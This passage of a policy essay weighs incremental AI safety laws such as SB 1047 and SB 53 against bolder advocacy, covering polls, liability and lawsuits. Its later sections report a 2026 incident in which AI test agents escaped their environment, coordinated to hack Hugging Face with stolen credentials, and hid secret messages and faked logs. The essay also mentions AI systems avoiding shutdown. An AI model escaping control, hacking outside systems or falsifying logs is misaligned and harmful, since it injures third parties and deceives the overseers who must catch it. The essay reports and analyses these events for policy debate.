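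Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, disagreed, replying that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He could not think of anyone who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, and said the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied Newsom certainly would not have. Shlegeris agreed that politicians had become more receptive, but thought this was almost entirely because AI had improved. He also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it was far from everything he wanted.

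Soares answered that he had not simply been asking for the same bill with more restrictions. He also thought that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown in experiments, had influenced politicians at least as much as the systems' raw capability had. He thought blunt advocates deserved much of the credit for telling those stories.

Soares and Alexander largely agreed that a franker bill would have been less likely to pass, though Soares added that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway, so a different bill could hardly have done worse. They disagreed mainly about the effect on debate, where the evidence is thin on both sides. Soares only suggested that SB 1047 might have turned Cruz and Vance against regulation, and people who disliked light rules on AI companies could easily have disliked severe ones more. Alexander thought the fight over SB 1047 had instead brought the safety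 movement's warnings to the attention of politicians and the public, and had forced opponents to say on the record that AI was not dangerous.

Some people who shared the fear also resisted bluntness. One participant in the exchange, arguing from a 25 percent chance of disaster rather than 90, would not simply tell officials that AI development should stop, because a badly run stop could make things much worse. He compared such a call to that of the Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but had not considered what might replace it.

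### ControlAI's attempt to tell lawmakers directly

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has tried something close to what Soares recommends. Its founder, Miotti (2026), argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that testing models before release and restricting exports "fall far short" of what the danger requires. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban.

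Miotti's best argument against spending years on smaller laws is that a ban may not stay enforceable. It is enforceable today because one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the chips, and the data centers are big enough to see from space. As algorithms and hardware improve, building superintelligence will take fewer resources, and Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years. If he is right, a series of modest laws could reach the necessary strength too late to be enforced.

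A ban also depends on rival countries holding back. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gave a numerical example of why they might. Suppose extinction is 50 percent likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent likely if your rival does, and 10 percent likely if neither of you rushes. If your rival is racing, getting there first lowers the risk by ten points, but if your rival is holding back, racing raises it by forty. So each country may do best by copying the other, and mutual restraint could be stable once each believes the other will hold back. Carlsmith acknowledged that this would fail if either government thought the danger was imaginary. He also feared that a badly designed attempt at restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

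Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, explained in February 2026 why the group did not wait for the Overton window to move. He said a campaign has to get a lawmaker's attention, give them the facts, persuade them to care, and find something they can do. In his view, most advocates concentrate on persuasion, which he thinks is the easiest part because lawmakers do not want to die. Most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about it. ControlAI had previously campaigned on issues including deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, and found it hard to tell whether it had achieved anything. After switching to direct briefings about extinction, it met more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and 112 backed its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one about extinction risk and one about a possible international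 ban on developing superintelligence.

That is roughly three supporters for every four lawmakers briefed, which is a high rate even if the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were already the most sympathetic. A critic in the discussion that followed counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 supporters. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had said much publicly about superintelligence. He also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of chatbots that same month, so a few dozen signatures may mean only that some MPs dislike AI.

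Alfour replied that he had only meant that experts were wrong to tell ControlAI it could not raise extinction and binding rules with politicians. The signatures support that claim, but they don't support his larger complaint that evaluation groups and cautious think tanks were diverting effort from what works, because nobody has shown that ControlAI's supporters will vote for a costly law. Another commenter thought politicians needed only information to sign a vague statement, but would need real persuasion to pass a law that stopped companies making a great deal of money.

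The statement was milder than ControlAI's goal. It warned about superintelligence and asked the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It did not ask for a ban, and a law like SB 1047 could have satisfied someone who signed it. Alfour plans to follow it with a series of public commitments, each harder to make than the last. This is also a strategy of small steps, but the steps change what politicians are willing to say rather than what companies have to do. By June 2026 Miotti counted more than 150 supporters across Britain and Canada.

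### Complaints that the laws do too little

Other critics were open to an incremental bill but thought SB 1047 had lost the parts that mattered. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) made this argument in *California SB 1047*, written for the Transparency Coalition, which wants companies to disclose more about their training data. They had admired Wiener's original bill but thought the August amendments had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They compared an attorney general who could sue only after a disaster to a regulator who ignores an oil company's drilling practices until there is a spill. They hoped the bill, if it passed, would be a foundation to build on, but feared that legislators would treat it as complete and say that AI had been dealt with.

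The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had the same fear. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he said the amendments had broken his heart. He expected companies worth trillions of dollars to easily overcome a reasonable-care standard, or to take the risk and let their lawyers deal with the consequences. But he still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, because it would protect whistleblowers and remind developers that they could be liable for carelessness. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told him that developers probably already had a duty to take reasonable care, but that a law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. Marcus also thought defeat would be worse than a weak law, because everyone would conclude that big technology companies always win, and would give up.

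Both accounts overstate what the amendments did. The bill kept its requirements for safety plans and yearly audits, and it still allowed injunctions before any harm occurred. The amendments did seriously weaken it by removing the fine for breaking rules when nobody was hurt or in imminent danger.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the worst damage had come in June, when Wiener changed the bill's definition of covered models, a change Mowshowitz called "The Big Flip". In his *Guide to SB 1047*, which discussed the August amendments, he judged many of the bill's changes to be strict improvements but thought a few of the latest compromises weakened its protections somewhat.

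The same complaint is much stronger against SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that SB 53 does not require a company to do anything about a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released. A company could write in its policy that it does almost nothing to prevent catastrophes because it considers them unimportant. A company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new policy. The law also gives California no emergency power to step in. Even Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

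ARI nevertheless called SB 53 a good first step for California. It opposed copying the law at the federal level, where its gaps would be much harder to fix. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53, while Congress can take years to change a law that everyone agrees is out of date. ARI wanted any federal law to include outside verification, minimum standards, and an agency able to update the rules and respond to emergencies. Its worry is more specific than the Transparency Coalition's. A weak state law does little damage if the state keeps improving it, but Congress could do a lot of damage by adopting it and forbidding states to go further.

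Carlsmith sketched what a strong domestic law would look like. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case (a documented argument that its system is safe) at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight. The company could not legally go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards. Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided whether to release, and an auditor would have checked compliance after the fact.

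### Making developers pay without proof of carelessness

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favors strict liability for the dangers peculiar to advanced AI, rather than SB 1047's negligence standard. A developer would have to pay for such harm even if it had been careful.

Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and the developer could reduce this to 2 percent by spending $20 million on safeguards. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by $10 million, so a court could reasonably decide that a sensible developer would skip them. If the accident then happened, the victims would bear the $1 billion loss under negligence, while the developer would bear it under strict liability.

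The developer would skip the safeguards under either rule, because they cost more than they save, but the rule affects whether it releases the model. If it expects to earn $25 million, it will release the model under negligence. Under strict liability it also has to count $30 million of expected damages, so it will keep the model back or look for a cheaper way to make it safe. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove which precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows what works.

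Strict liability does not fully cover the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction there is nobody to sue. Weil would have courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one, and would require developers to carry insurance. His approach works only if smaller accidents come first. California went the other way with SB 53, which Transformer described as a bill "designed to implement independent recommendations without spooking industry critics".

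### What voters told pollsters

Advocates on every side claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, polled Californians about SB 1047 several times. In July 2024, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* gave respondents arguments for and against the bill and found 59 percent in favor. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 64 percent support among technology workers in the same poll.

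A Bold Decision poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, got a very different result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that only 28 percent supported SB 1047. Bold Decision first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then described SB 1047 as a law under which small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument for the bill. The bill's cost threshold would have spared most such firms.

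To settle the matter, AIPI wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found that 62 percent supported the bill, as did a majority of Republicans. The bill's sponsors also commissioned polls, and the highest figure came from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

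| Poll (2024) | Sample | What respondents read | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California voters | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, August | California voters | The bill before Anthropic's changes | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines on startups and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
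| AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's duties, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action, September | Registered voters nationwide | Safety tests, safeguards and accountability to the attorney general | 80% wanted Newsom to sign | not given |
| David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety | California voters | Much the same description as YouGov's | 77% | not given |

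The poll that Ball helped to write deserves the most weight. Even in that poll, support weakened as respondents learned more. After reading a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent sided with supporters of the bill and 28 percent with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, the split was 48 to 33. Voters' answers also differed between polls on whether California should act. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to Congress. Bold Decision did not mention that Congress might do nothing, and 51 percent of its respondents preferred federal rules.

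Voters may be willing to go further than legislators did. AIPI's August poll found that most Californians supported the bill as it stood before Anthropic's amendments and opposed making it less aggressive. *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, found that most voters in Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic AI risk.

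None of these pollsters asked people to choose between a modest law now and a ban on superintelligence later, so the results don't show which strategy the public prefers. They also don't show how much voters care about the issue, and AIPI acknowledged in 2024 that voters cared less about AI than about other issues. Newsom could veto a bill with 62 percent support partly because few Californians were likely to base their vote on it.

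## How the laws fared after the veto, and what that says about each strategy

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of the evidence about how it works comes from one event that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for information that would help them pass the test. According to the state's emergency office, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Within weeks OpenAI was asking for a stronger law. By November, California had sued the company under laws that predate SB 53.

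### Whether SB 53 led to anything stronger

Well before the break-in, people were arguing about whether companies were obeying SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying. The law requires no outside check of compliance. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 gives the public only a "disclosure of intentions".

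On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to provide better protection against models that get around their developer's security. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" in a post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

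OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover a model that rented a server and copied itself there, or one that sabotaged its developer's safety research. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, still welcomed the request because many policymakers had not realized that a model can be dangerous before its release. But the legislative session was about to end, so OpenAI had little chance of getting the change that year, and it did not say whether it would do the monitoring anyway.

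On September 9, Newsom signed two other laws, both on outside audits, which legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a system for approving independent organizations to assess AI models. These organizations must have relevant expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The system is voluntary and starts on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

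Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by another state law, and SB 53 requires none. It is also unclear what auditors will measure. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 described a commission that would write a "minimum compliance standard" and a tougher "advanced safety standard", but McNerney's summary of the signed law mentions only working groups to gather views on standards.

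The break-in cannot have inspired these laws, because both bills predate it. Newsom's working group had recommended independent evaluation in June 2025, and Hinton and Bengio had backed SB 813. The summer's events probably made the bills easier to pass and sign. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported SB 813's passage on August 30, and OpenAI endorsed both bills in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 was clearly a response to the break-in, although the existing law gave the company something specific to amend. This fits Raemon's idea of groundwork, but it also fits the view that legislators act after a scare whatever laws already exist.

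Some evidence suggests that SB 53 has also served as a substitute for a stronger law. When Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked about the veto of SB 1047 after the break-in, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored the governor's signing of SB 53. The Transparency Coalition had feared that legislators would say something similar. A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The yearly audits under SB 1047 would have begun in January 2026, six months before the break-in. California now has a way to approve auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them.

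The spokesperson also said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and the law requires the state to review it every year. The 2027 session will be a fair test of whether legislators will strengthen it. Making audits compulsory or extending reporting to models in testing would expand SB 53 much as its backers hoped, but if legislators leave it unchanged after a year like 2026, it is hard to see what would persuade them to act later.

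Politicians' language changed faster than the law did. On September 3, Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, joined other lawmakers in calling for companies to slow AI development. Wiener still would not support a full pause, saying that anyone could already download open models, but Senator Bernie Sanders did. More than a thousand AI company employees had also asked Washington for a way to slow the race. These calls came after the break-in. The timing fits Buck Shlegeris's view that politicians respond to AI's progress, but it also fits Nate Soares's view that they respond to stories of systems misbehaving.

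### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and counted more than 17,000 automated actions by the attacker, according to KQED. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure how well the models could hack. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and some 700 joined the attack.

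*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that SB 53, the RAISE Act as signed and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a reportable incident in identical terms. Only the category for a model that deceives its developer, which has three conditions, could apply to the break-in, because the other categories require kinds of harm that the break-in did not cause.

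One condition is that the model used deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had hidden anything. The nonprofit evaluator METR later found that they had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. Another condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company, so the break-in probably meets this condition too.

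The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The law's definition, set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), lists cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention and escape from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's critics could argue that the agents did both. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

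Even a mandatory report would have contained little, since existing laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. They proposed that companies report loss of control and model theft even when nobody is harmed, and that agencies have the power to demand details.

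Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, though the case is less clear than he suggested. No court has applied the vetoed bill, so the answer depends on its wording. Its safety incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for and a critical failure of the controls on a model, and the break-in involved both. An incident did not have to involve deception or actual harm, but it had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a raid on a software platform was far from causing $500 million of damage.

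Only some of SB 1047's other duties would have applied to this test. The ban on releasing a dangerous model made an exception for testing, so it would not have stopped the test. The duties that began before training would have been in force, including the requirement that the developer be able to shut the model down. But that ability helps only if the company knows something is wrong, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

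The attorney general could have sought a fine if a breach of those duties had led to theft, which is plausible because the agents used stolen credentials. The main question would then have been whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, OpenAI could have argued in court that its precautions were no worse than anyone else's. Neil had predicted this weakness in 2024.

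The RAISE Act as passed described reportable incidents in much the same way as SB 1047. But its safety duties applied only when a developer was about to deploy a model, and its definition of deployment excluded testing, so they would have done little about a model that OpenAI was still evaluating. The ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed first among the differences from SB 53, did not cover testing either. The signed version was not yet in force, and would probably have led to the same result as SB 53 if it had been. It also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that a company has tested only in California.

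| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? | Probably | No, according to the state | Probably | Probably not |
| Did safety duties cover a model still in testing? | Yes | Only through the company's own plan | Mostly not | Only through the company's own plan |
| Would a ban on dangerous models have stopped the test? | No, testing was exempt | No such ban | No, testing was exempt | No such ban |

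A 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in this case, because Hugging Face disclosed it publicly and OpenAI followed within five days. It could matter more for incidents that companies keep quiet. Reuters later linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

Mandatory audits might have helped more. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have required an auditor to check whether OpenAI was following its safety plan, even if the company wanted to leave something out.

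### Lawsuits under older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which California uses against all kinds of businesses, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a company can be liable under the unfair competition law for breaking another statute.

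Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used an environment with known weaknesses to test models it knew were dangerous. He says the company broke its own policies and overlooked signs, weeks before the attack, that its agents were already getting out. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

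SB 53 could be most useful in addressing the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies. The law's fines for departing from a published safety plan apply even if the incident that exposed the departure did not have to be reported. A ruling on the allegation would show whether the plans bind companies in practice.

Dean Ball had argued that courts could handle harms under existing law, and the suit partly supports his view, since the state did not need a frontier AI law to bring it. But the state learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Lawsuits under general law work better when another law has already made companies disclose the facts, which SB 53's reporting rule failed to do here.

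A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would come close to a pause at the five companies, without legislation. That is a lot to ask of a trial judge, who could more easily order one company to fix its test environment. But even a partial win could give advocates who want to hold out for stronger laws a route that does not depend on Newsom or Congress.

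### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could override all of these state laws. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The California Department of Justice lobbied against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the move to strike it, was worried mainly about children and musicians. Laws on catastrophic risk survived partly because the ban would also have overridden laws that far more senators cared about.

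Ted Cruz had led the effort for the ban in the Senate. Soares suggested that he was one of the Republicans who had hardened against AI regulation because of SB 1047. Cruz's role fits this, but the vote suggests that any backlash was not widespread. Cruz also voted to remove the ban once its defeat was clear.

The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed limiting federal funds for states with burdensome AI rules (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal law to replace state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

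White House pressure may work better on the president's own party. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that the White House tried to kill HB 286 in Republican-led Utah, calling it "unfixable". The bill would have made developers disclose their safety and child-protection plans, but imposing only this fairly light duty was not enough to protect it.

Copying SB 53 gave states some protection against another argument for preemption, that companies cannot follow fifty different rulebooks. MultiState (2025) predicted that aligning New York's law with California's would make that complaint harder to sustain. But the states also copied SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, so companies might not have to report a break-in like July's in any of the three. Matching laws also give Congress a text it could easily adopt. Under OpenAI's version of this plan, compatible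 state laws would become the national standard. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", though Calvin said it sounded like "normal federalism" to him.

If Congress adopted SB 53's rules as a floor, states could add to them. California could require audits, and New York could restore its ban on deploying dangerous models. If Congress adopted the rules as a ceiling, states could add nothing, and the gaps in SB 53 would last until Congress changed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned about this in November 2025 and pointed to the RAISE Act's requirement of reasonable safeguards as a better model.

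In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike SB 53, it would let the government block a model, but only if the government proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 1047 allowed something similar after its August amendments. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main safety bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Such a bill could improve on SB 53 in one respect while preventing states from going further in others, so advocates would have to weigh its preemption clause as much as its safety rules.

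The politics have changed since the 2025 vote. Democrats won back Congress in November 2026 promising to regulate AI, and Trump has said he is open to more guardrails. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and thinks it could come early in 2027. Miles Brundage pointed out in the *Guardian* that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws.

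Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two California Democrats who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI, through an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the break-in. Two years after the veto, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.
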